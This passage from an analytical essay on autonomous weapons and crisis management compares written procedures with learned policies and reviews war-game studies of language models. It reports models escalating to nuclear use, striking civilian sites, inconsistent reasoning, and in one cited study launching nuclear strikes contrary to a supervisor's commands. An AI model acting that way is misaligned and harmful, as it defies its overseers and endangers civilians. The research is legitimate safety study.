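In the last row, each rule triggers a response slightly milder than the action that provoked it, and the same speed ends the clash before anyone in the capital hears of it. Speed therefore magnifies the combined effect of the two rules, and a difference of two percentage points separates a disaster from a non-event. Each side can test its own rule thoroughly, but not against the adversary's, which is secret.

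Real fighting would be slower than this. Missiles take minutes to arrive and ships run out of them, so 450 exchanges in a quarter of an hour are plausible only for actions such as jamming, cyberattacks and radar locks. It would also help if one side's software had to stop after five exchanges and wait for an officer. Force would have risen by only 5 percent, and the other side would have nothing new to answer. This limit would fail if the other side's rule were the kind Laird fears, which treats a pause as an opening.

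Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses the "flash crash" of 2010 to explain how autonomous weapons might start a "flash war." In the crash, trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but military losses such as a sunken ship would be permanent.

### Weapons and policy in 2026

Automatic defenses are well established. Besides Patriot and Aegis, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists active protection systems, which intercept rockets fired at armored vehicles. The foundation considers all of these less likely to cause escalation than offensive systems because they mainly shoot at incoming weapons, though they could still cause it by misidentifying an aircraft.

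Many of the AI systems prominent in recent wars find targets for people to attack. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, American forces widely used the Maven Smart System in bombing Iran, and had earlier used it to send Ukraine dozens of possible Russian targets a day. Israel used a system called Lavender to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, and some reports put its error rate at around 10 percent. These systems are not autonomous weapons as long as a person orders the attack, but their users face the same temptation as the Patriot crews to trust the label on the screen.

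The United States is moving toward greater autonomy. Its Replicator program, which began in August 2023, aimed to deploy thousands of expendable autonomous systems. In September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. By early December the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

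The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not clearly require anyone to approve each shot. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that critics find this too vague and that a senior official can grant a waiver. Hawley's experience supports the critics. Air-defense systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which he thought often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

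The meaning of "autonomous weapon" is disputed. The directive's 2012 definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would include Patriot in automatic mode. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

Governments have also discussed limits at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sacks notes that China called for a binding ban in 2016, then published a plan the next year that became the basis for developing its own autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation expected arms control to be much harder for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons, because much of the technology is civilian or exists only as software. Inspectors can count Patriot launchers, but a battery's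 crew can change the setting that determines whether it waits for permission to fire.

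## Learned machine policies compared with written procedures

Engineers wrote out Patriot's criteria for recognizing a missile, so investigators could later identify which one had been too broad. Many newer systems instead follow a learned policy, a mapping from what the machine observes to what it does that comes from training and that nobody has written out as rules.

### How a machine learns a policy

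Suppose a country sends uncrewed fighters to patrol its sea border at night. An unidentified aircraft approaches and does not answer the radio. A written procedure for the fighters might read:

1. Call the aircraft twice on the international distress frequency.
2. If it does not answer, fly alongside and flash the fighter's lights.
3. Fire only if the aircraft has crossed the border, ignored both signals and turned toward a defended site.

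A learned policy for the same job could be a small neural network, a program that passes numbers through several stages of multiplication and addition. It takes in the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, distance from the border and time without a radio reply, and outputs the probabilities of following, warning and firing. With 100 units in the middle stage, it has 903 adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

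Engineers can set them by reward. The network plays through millions of simulated approaches, a program scores each outcome, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that actions with good scores become more likely. The scores might be:

| | Aircraft is an attacker | Aircraft is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter fires | +10 | −100 |
| Fighter holds fire | −10 | 0 |

If the chance that the aircraft is an attacker is *p*, firing earns 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, and holding fire earns −10*p*. Firing scores better when *p* is above 83 percent. If the engineers cut the penalty for hitting an airliner to 20, that threshold falls to 50 percent. The engineers may therefore decide how sure the network must be before it fires, the same choice that faced the captain of the *Vincennes*, without ever discussing it. The network also learns to estimate *p* from simulated traffic, so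 it will fire too readily if the simulation has too few airliners.

The other method is to train the network on recordings of past interceptions, adjusting it until it does what the pilots did. The network also copies the pilots' bad habits, so one trained on the Chinese interceptions off Hainan in early 2001 might have learned to pass within 30 feet of another aircraft.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, combine the two methods. They first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then people rate their answers, and further training rewards the kind people prefer.

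The file for the border fighter's network contains 903 decimal numbers. None of them stands for "airliner", because each one affects the response to many different aircraft. An engineer could trace the arithmetic for one approaching aircraft, but this would not show how the network will respond to the next. A language model has billions of parameters. Researchers can identify some concepts inside such models, but they cannot translate a whole model into a written procedure.

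### Following a rule and matching it

The country could instead program its written procedure directly into the fighter. Software can easily check whether an aircraft has crossed a line on a map. Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that rules requiring judgment are much harder to program. Schieman's example is a treaty that requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. How strict that rule is depends on the meaning of "reasonable", which varies between communities.

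Many rules also make sense only alongside others. Lawyers read a 1907 treaty's ban on killing an enemy "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer could hardly guess from the wording. Rules sometimes conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but local rules of engagement have let soldiers fire on unmarked ones that may be carrying the wounded. People routinely handle such problems without being able to explain how.

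Schieman thinks that a machine trained on lawful actions would learn only something close to the law. It might spare civilians only in the situations its training covered, whereas the ban on deliberately attacking them has no exceptions. Because the network can't be read, nobody could be sure whether it had learned the ban or the narrower rule. Schieman still has some sympathy for the view that commanders only need a machine whose actions comply with the law, whether or not it represents the law anywhere.

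### What leaders can inspect

Language models have become good at answering questions about military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, American rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. But a model, like an officer, may pass an exam on the rules and still break them, so simulations are a better test of whether it follows them.

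Much of this work builds on an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The experiment tested five models in three opening scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. All the models escalated at first, in ways the researchers could not predict, and most of them chose violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. These models are now obsolete, as are those in *Human vs. Machine*, which agreed with human experts on about half of 21 possible actions.

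*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design to an air war among six countries, in which models could order strikes on targets including hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played 30 games. Llama-3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian site in two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth.

GPT-4o scored 95 percent on Johns and colleagues' exam. It averaged only 1.5 civilian strikes per game, out of as many as 252 actions, but the law allows none. Schieman feared roughly this gap between knowing a rule and reliably acting on it.

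### What leaders can predict

A leader who has read the border procedure knows that the fighter should not fire before the aircraft crosses the line. If the fighter follows a learned policy instead, the only way for the leader to learn when it would fire is to have somebody run many simulated approaches and count the results.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by country and wording. They gave each model every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23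 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time (0.85^5), so the 43 percent figure makes the models seem less consistent than they are. Part of the variation came from "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. An operator can turn this down, but a consistent model is not always cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

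The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than most changes of wording did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may be partly appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. However, a leader who had tested a model on one country's crises could badly misjudge what it would recommend in another's.

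### What an adversary can predict

Pilots who fly near the border every week would soon learn a written procedure that has fighters call twice and then flash their lights. They could also observe a learned policy, but its behavior in ordinary encounters may not reliably predict what it would do in a rare one.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides wrote an assessment, forecast the other's move and announced an intention. They then chose from 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action did not have to match what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight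 options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 looked like the easiest model to predict until it played games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually by holding back, but won six of the eight games with one. With a deadline, its median peak level of escalation on Payne's 1,000-point scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack). Even with a deadline, it never chose all-out nuclear war, though simulated accidents took it to that level twice.

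In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. It noted in its assessment that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat and that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's forecast relied on Allison's rule that tomorrow will resemble today, and it failed because the approaching deadline led GPT-5.2 to act in a way it had not before.

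The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not have caused the change. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Two players repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and four models played a total of 80 games under each version of the rules. When the players did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in war, compared with 100 percent when they knew it would last exactly ten rounds. Letting players exchange messages when the length was unknown reduced the share of games ending in war to 42.5 percent.

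Game theory predicts the deadline effect. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so players who expect one have a reason to strike earlier. The models may therefore have been reasoning well about a bad situation. People feel similar pressure, as the Soviet officers on Sakhalin did in 1983 when the Korean airliner was about to leave their airspace. But a pilot near the border could not know whether training had made a machine-controlled fighter more likely to fire at such a moment.

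A model's written reasons do not solve this problem, even for the model's owner. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

### Situations unlike the training

Suppose the aircraft at the border is an airliner that has lost all electrical power and drifts across the line without lights or radio. The written procedure does not mention this case, but it still requires holding fire unless the plane turns toward a defended site, and leaders could have worked that out beforehand. The network will also produce an answer, possibly with great confidence, and its output may not show that its training included no such case. Schieman notes that networks perform well on cases that fall between their training examples and much worse on cases outside that range.

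Conditions on board a fighter can also differ from those in the laboratory. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Decisions became much worse when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to run on small computers. Small models broke the law of war in nearly 70 percent of the legal tests. Making the models reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. A fighter that cannot count on a radio link would probably have to carry a small or compressed model.

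A model's decision can change with the language of the prompt, even when the military situation stays the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenseless rival with nuclear weapons. Each run consisted of a single decision, and each model completed 30 runs for every combination of three scenarios and four languages. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the contest was evenly balanced, the rates were 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese.

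Claude's launch rate depended more on the language of its analysis than on the language of the question. In the scenario where the country was winning, the launch rate for the English question rose from 40 to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to write out the analysis in English. When the instruction was to analyze the same question in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. A written procedure is unlikely to permit a nuclear strike in one language and forbid it in another unless it has been mistranslated.

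### Revising a policy

After shooting down an airliner, a government could add a line to its border procedure within hours. A rushed change can be dangerous, as the 2003 order to put Patriot launchers on standby showed, but at least everyone can see what has changed.

Engineers revise the learned policy by changing the scores or examples and training it again. Doubling the penalty for hitting an airliner, from 100 to 200, raises the threshold for firing on any aircraft, including bombers, from 83 to 91 percent. The engineers then have to repeat their tests, because retraining can alter behavior they didn't mean to change. They could also put a written rule around the network, such as a lock that prevents firing outside the border. This works well for anything that software can check exactly.

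Language models allow a quicker fix, because an operator can simply change their instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried this in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game, using a small model called Mistral-7B. They ran ten games for each change:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
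| Add about 50 words of research findings on escalation | About 5.9 | 8 percent |
| Have the model consider how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Turn temperature down from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Have the model consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57 percent |

The last change also eliminated nuclear strikes, which had averaged 0.08 per country per game. The background information, which most resembles a page from a manual, had the least effect. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered every time would have scored very well.

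Adl and Williams (2026) ran 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*. All eight models escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back to near its original level, at least in English.

Neither experiment gave a model full rules of engagement to follow, so it is still unclear how well such rules would restrain one in a crisis. There is also evidence that models can disregard an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

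### Whether all copies err together

Forty border fighters running the same network would be even more likely to make the same mistakes than pilots trained from one manual, as would Patriot batteries running the same software. An adversary who found the network's weakness by trial and error could exploit it anywhere along the border.

Buying models from several companies might make their behavior less uniform. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models. They found none on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. In Touchent's experiment, five models from five different companies launched in most runs, whatever the language. These models may well have learned from much of the same public text.

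Rivals could also end up with the same model. In Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. One game of each is very little evidence, but restraint works better when the opponent shares it.

### How far the experiments apply

Some of the models' violence comes from the design of the games. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The launch rates exclude those refusals, which may be the safest response.

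Fixed answer choices also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

Because small changes in wording have such large effects, the 40 percent figure is Claude's launch rate for only one question, not its overall rate. Staff officers will also word their questions differently, often without realizing that it matters, so this sensitivity is a problem for anyone relying on the answers. It is hard to say whether people would do better, because Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, who might also have changed their minds from one day to the next.

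The models in these experiments also differ from the systems that armed forces use. A military version has its own instructions, documents and tools, and companies often replace their models. The network on a border fighter would probably be smaller, faster and trained for one task. The experiments are therefore better evidence about machines that advise staffs and leaders than about autonomous weapons. Machines are also more likely to have an advisory role in nuclear matters, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

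### Who sets the policy

A government writes its own rules of engagement, and its lawyers and officers can argue over every word. When a government buys a trained model, the company that trained it has already made many of the choices by selecting the training text and deciding which answers to reward. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 restrained, but could not confirm this without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

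A company may also want to limit what its customers do with a model. Drinkall lists American defense contracts for language models, including awards in July 2025 to Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to help with planning and targeting. Anthropic later sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

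On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

This argument has some merit, because a supplier can retrain a model and change how the model treats an unidentified aircraft without changing any text that an officer would read. But a supplier that accepts every military use could do the same, so excluding Anthropic does not remove the risk. The Pentagon would still have to test each new version or take control of the training. The limits Anthropic asked for were at least in plain words that the government could read and reject.

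The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

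## What crisis management requires and what military operations require

In a crisis, armed forces have to serve their government's strategy, whether officers or machines carry out the procedures. In *Presidential Control of Force* (1967), Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, compared the Korean War with the Cuban missile crisis and drew up seven requirements for using limited force without starting a larger war. Most of them conflict with something commanders need to fight well.

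### The lesson of Korea

In September 1950 General MacArthur defeated the North Korean army at Inchon, and President Truman's administration adopted the more ambitious aim of unifying Korea. On 8 October Truman told MacArthur to keep going if major Chinese units appeared, as long as MacArthur judged that his forces had "a reasonable chance of success."

By mid-November MacArthur's forces were spreading out dangerously as they moved toward the Chinese border. The British repeatedly urged Washington to pull them back. Truman's three chief advisers were worried too and apparently agreed that the orders should change, but each thought someone else should tell the president. At the end of the month China attacked with a large force, and the UN forces began a long retreat with heavy losses.

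MacArthur had not exceeded his orders. Truman had followed the usual American practice of giving a commander an objective and leaving the operations to him, and he later defended it: "You pick your man, you've got to back him up." George concluded that a president must also personally set a limit on acceptable costs and risks. This is sound, but closer control of the army would not have been enough, because officials one level below the president already had the worrying information and it did not reach him.

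### George's requirements

George distinguished "gross military capabilities", meaning everything a country's forces could do, from "usable options", the actions a president would be willing to order in a crisis. Kennedy had plenty of gross capabilities in October 1962. George based his list of requirements for usable options on accounts of how the ExComm compared an air strike with a blockade. In a later version of the list, which Bouchard reproduces, George replaced accuracy and the rule against driving the opponent to escalate with requirements to show a wish to negotiate and to leave a way out of the crisis.

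| Requirement | What it asks for | Military need it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential control | The president approves each military step and can change the plan as it unfolds | Initiative on the scene |
| Clear and appropriate demonstration | Actions show resolve to get what the president has demanded, no more and no less | Freedom to move forces for safety or supply |
| Confidence and accuracy | Small forces do the job reliably, with little other damage | Numbers, as insurance against failure |
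| No push to escalate | The opponent does not have to hit back at once to limit the damage | A first blow heavy enough to matter |
| Coordination with diplomacy | Messages and proposals go before, with or after each action | Surprise |
| Pauses | The opponent has time to assess each action and reply | Speed and momentum |
| No impression of large-scale war | Actions do not look like the start of a general attack | Readiness for war and protection of one's own forces |
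| Wish to negotiate (later list) | Actions show a preference for a settlement over a military solution | Steady pressure on a weakened enemy |
| A way out (later list) | The opponent can stop without giving up its fundamental interests | Decisive victory |

By George's count, the air strike failed five of the original seven tests. It was not guaranteed to destroy every missile, it would have looked like preparation for an invasion, and it might have killed enough Soviet soldiers to force Khrushchev to retaliate. Robert Kennedy said in 1964 that an estimate of 25,000 Cuban civilian deaths had also influenced his brother. The military need for surprise conflicted especially sharply with crisis management, because a warning would have given the other side time to prepare, but an attack without one invited the comparison with Pearl Harbor.

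The blockade did well on presidential control, diplomacy, pauses and not looking like general war. George thought it weak or uncertain as a demonstration, because stopping ships did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. He was also unsure whether it would provoke escalation.

George derived the requirements from the decision to choose the blockade, mostly as Kennedy's aides described it, so it is unsurprising that they favor the blockade. A fair test would apply them to a crisis he had not used. George also warned that circumstances in 1962 had been unusually favorable and that using force so precisely was bound to have severe limits.

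### Where the requirements are hardest to meet

Pauses help a government's own leaders as well as its opponent. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) describes how officials under severe stress may at first deny a problem or blame someone else for it, then recover and deal with it sensibly. Truman's first response to the Chinese intervention in Korea was to blame the Republicans. Recovery takes time, which a sudden crisis may not allow.

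Commanders have good reasons to dislike pauses. A single missile can put a warship out of action, so American naval doctrine in the 1980s stressed destroying the ship or aircraft that carried the missile before it could fire. The threat of cyberattack may add to the pressure to act quickly. Stephen Cimbala and Adam Lowther, in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart), argue that a government afraid of losing its warning and command networks may prefer to strike while they still work. They present this as a danger and cite no case of it happening.

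It is just as hard for a state to prepare for war and still look peaceful. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s called for sending the fleet forward early in a crisis with the Soviet Union, before any fighting. Admiral James Watkins argued in 1986 that the strategy depended on "speed and decisiveness in national decisionmaking." A president following George's advice would have delayed that decision or sent the ships a few at a time. *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) describes the same difficulty with alerts. Each side wants to show that it is ready to fight if attacked but will not attack first, and the opponent sees only the preparations.

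Presidential control is also risky if an enemy can remove the president. Steinbruner reported estimates that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's nuclear weapons would have been enough to disable the other's command system. In a crisis, fear of such an attack drives the shift toward positive control, which loosens the control George wanted. Steinbruner concluded that governments should try to prevent severe crises rather than count on managing them safely.

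George had become less confident by 1986. He wrote that both superpowers knew the requirements of crisis management, but that their leaders might be unable to apply them in a particular crisis. He considered it urgent to ask whether crisis management could still work once each side ordered alerts to protect itself.

### Bouchard's three tensions

George's list describes what political leaders want. Bouchard grouped the resulting conflicts with military needs into three tensions:

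- Diplomatic bargaining against the needs of military operations.
- Control from the top against flexibility and instant decisions on the scene.
- Carrying out political missions in the crisis against staying ready to fight a war.

Bouchard then judged how serious each had been in the four crises of his study:

| | Taiwan Strait 1958 | Cuba 1962 | Middle East 1967 | Middle East 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
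| Diplomacy against operations | Moderate | Serious | Moderate | Serious |
| Control against flexibility | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Serious |
| Crisis missions against war readiness | Serious | Serious | Minor | Moderate |

These are one analyst's judgments, but details from the 1958 Quemoy crisis help explain them. The most efficient way to supply Quemoy would have been to send American landing ships right up to the beach. Washington ruled this out because Chinese guns might have hit them, so the two navies had to improvise. The head of the US Navy also worried that, with so many ships committed near Taiwan, he would struggle to respond to fighting elsewhere.

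Keeping forces ready for war can leave a government with no usable option in a crisis. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the closest American aircraft were on alert in South Korea, equipped for nuclear missions. Their commander ordered crews to refit them with conventional weapons, but the crews could not do this quickly enough to help the ship.

Bouchard thought the tension over control grew with the size and length of an operation, and with leaders' fear of war. If so, leaders try hardest to direct their forces during the largest and longest operations.

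### The cost of close control

One person can supervise only a small part of a large military operation. On 22 October 1962, American commanders moved 161 air-defense fighters and began dispersing 183 bombers. If a president had spent ten minutes on each of those 344 aircraft, working sixteen hours a day, he would have needed more than three and a half days, not counting any time for ships, submarines and missiles.

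Trying to do more than this can make control worse. Washington's requests for detail in 1962 added to the heavy message traffic that delayed urgent orders by up to two days. Leaders also tend to focus on a few visible operations, which may not be the dangerous ones. Kennedy and McNamara, for example, were closely watching the quarantine line when a U-2 flew to the North Pole.

Another drawback of Kennedy's close involvement in the operations was that civilian officials told the Joint Chiefs little about the diplomacy. Officers who do not know what their government is trying to achieve cannot warn it that a planned operation will interfere with its aims. Bouchard thought the Chiefs could have understood the president's aims without seeing the sensitive messages.

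Bouchard concluded, to his surprise, that the greatest danger of war might come from decisions at the top. Officers on the scene usually knew more about the local situation and were less likely to assume the worst. He advised that after an incident, leaders should spend their time explaining it to the other side and leave the tactics alone. The hunt for B-59 partly supports this, since a commander at sea refused the request to drop full-size depth charges. Korea is a strong counterexample, since MacArthur was on the scene and badly underestimated how many Chinese troops he faced.

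### Choosing slower operations

A government can make control easier by choosing an operation that moves slowly. A blockade divides into steps, such as following a ship, hailing it and boarding it, and a president can delay any of them. According to George, this let Kennedy slow events down to give both sides time to think, or speed them up to add pressure.

The blockade gave the Soviets time to continue work on the missiles, which Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, called its greatest drawback compared with an air strike. The Joint Chiefs complained that gradual pressure would also put Cuba on guard and make a later attack harder. If Khrushchev had used the delay to finish the sites and then refused to back down, historians might now cite the blockade as an example of the dangers of moving slowly.

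Military units sometimes have to act quickly even when their government wants to be patient. The *Stark*'s crew had about two minutes between the first missile launch and the first hit.

### Supervising without directing

Military control ranges from tight to loose. Under the tightest control, a superior orders each action. The next tightest method is control by negation, in which subordinates act unless the superior overrules them. This was the general method of the 1962 quarantine. Under looser control, the superior only monitors events, and under the loosest, a commander who is out of contact relies entirely on written guidance. American forces can switch methods during an operation, and officers prefer negation to direct orders when their superiors insist on close control.

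Negation requires much less communication because silence counts as approval. But a president who does not understand a report will not object to it, and the commander may take that silence as consent. The method works best when leaders already know which actions to veto.

They can make sure of this by reserving a few specific decisions for themselves. In 1962 captains needed White House permission to board a ship, but they still decided how to follow one. Similarly, in American practice a commander on the scene may order self-defense, but only the president may order retaliation. Bouchard found that Kennedy limited the military's usual freedom to defend itself in just one area. When Cuban gunners fired on reconnaissance planes, pilots could not call in an attack on the guns, because Kennedy treated that as retaliation.

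This is probably the least demanding of the remedies, since leaders make only a handful of decisions and the rest of the operation doesn't change. It does require someone with authority to be reachable, which General Pliyev was not on 27 October. Everyone must also understand the name of the decision in the same way. In 2003, by Hawley's account, an American officer ordered Patriot launchers "to ready" without meaning that they should fire.

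### Settling the rules beforehand

Rules of engagement let leaders make decisions before they are too busy to make them well. Kennedy and McNamara reviewed the rules for the quarantine in advance and settled on ones close to the Navy's normal peacetime rules. Much of the benefit may have come from the review itself, because they learned what their captains were allowed to do.

Leaders would have difficulty reading all the orders that apply in a crisis. Cimbala quotes George on the "exceedingly large number of often complex standing orders" that take effect as a crisis begins and deepens. He adds that leaders who approve a higher alert level may not realize that looser rules of engagement can come with it. Staff officers could help by attaching to every alert plan a short list of the actions an adversary would notice and the changes in permission to fire. They would need to revise the list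 regularly, and it would cover only the effects they had thought of.

Reviewing the rules early does not remove the trade-off between sparing airliners and stopping attackers. Very detailed rules work only in the situations their writers imagined.

Commanders can prepare more simply by canceling scheduled activities. Bouchard found that the American chain of command normally canceled exercises by forces involved in a crisis, mostly because it needed those forces elsewhere, and that this helped to prevent accidents. Some other activities still went ahead, including the Atlas test at Vandenberg and the air-sampling flights in 1962.

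### Agreements on air and sea encounters

All these remedies work on only one side, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, regulates what both countries' ships and aircraft do near each other. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or to shine searchlights on its bridge. Aircraft may not make mock attacks on ships or drop objects dangerously close to them. The two navies also agreed to give notice of dangerous activities on the high seas and to review incidents every year.

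A rule like this might have spared B-59's crew the searchlight of a destroyer passing at 500 yards. It would not have helped them earlier that day, because the agreement does not regulate the pursuit of a submerged submarine. The agreement also sets no minimum distance between ships. In October 1973, seventeen months after the signing, American and Soviet warships in the Mediterranean were targeting each other at close range, and the agreement's ban on provocative behavior did not remove the advantage of firing first.

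The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China set up talks between officers about safety at sea, but no detailed rules for encounters. It was in force when American and Chinese aircraft collided off Hainan in 2001. A 2014 memorandum added rules of behavior for ships, and a 2015 annex extended them to aircraft. The rules are voluntary, and the talks have proved easy to interrupt. China suspended them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, and they resumed in April 2024.

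A navy gives up little of military value in these agreements, only behavior it would resent from others. The agreements are most useful against carelessness and bravado. A voluntary rule will not stop a government that wants its pilots to frighten foreign aircraft away, but it makes it easier for the other side to make a specific complaint.

### What an autonomous system could follow

Software can follow some of these rules better than people do. A ban on shining a searchlight at a ship's bridge is easy to program. The 1972 agreement also requires aircraft commanders to be cautious and prudent when they approach, which is much harder to program.

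Suppose a navy sends armed, uncrewed boats to patrol a disputed strait and builds in three limits. A boat may not cross a line on the map. After firing once, it must wait thirty minutes for an officer's permission to fire again. If it receives nothing from headquarters for ten minutes, it returns to base.

Engineers could test all three, and no boat would break them out of anger or fear. But the enemy could exploit each one. Enemy ships could shelter behind the line. During a thirty-minute pause, a ship making 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles and escape or move into a better position. The automatic return would bring back a weapon that has lost contact, but an enemy could then clear the strait of boats just by jamming the radio.

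The pause would also need an exception for defense. A boat that had to wait half an hour before shooting down a second incoming missile would be lost. Its designers could let it intercept missiles freely but require it to get permission before attacking the ship that launched them, much like the American distinction between self-defense and retaliation. Naval officers would object, perhaps rightly, that destroying the launching ship first is the better defense.

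Engineers can therefore build some presidential control into the software by locking named actions, and they can build in pauses too. They can at least measure accuracy, provided the tests resemble the real strait. Coordinating with diplomacy is harder, because the boats can obey a new order but cannot detect that an ambassador is about to deliver an offer and that a warning shot would be badly timed.

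The remaining requirements depend on what the opponent will think. If twenty of the boats turn around together and head for port, the other government might see a concession, a scheduled refueling, or a navy clearing the area before a missile strike. Its interpretation depends on what it expects, what the rest of the fleet is doing, and what the two sides said to each other that morning. A programmer cannot reduce "leave the opponent a way out" to a distance or a time limit, because the opponent decides what counts as a way out.

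Officials could ask a language model to estimate how the move will look to the other side, but in Payne's crisis games, Claude's forecast of GPT-5.2 failed when it mattered most. People have a poor record too, as the American alerts of 1969 and 1973 showed.

Leaders could reduce the guesswork by telling the other side about the limits in advance. If both governments knew that the boats went home whenever they lost contact, a sudden withdrawal would be less alarming. But the other side would also know that it could make the boats leave by breaking that contact.
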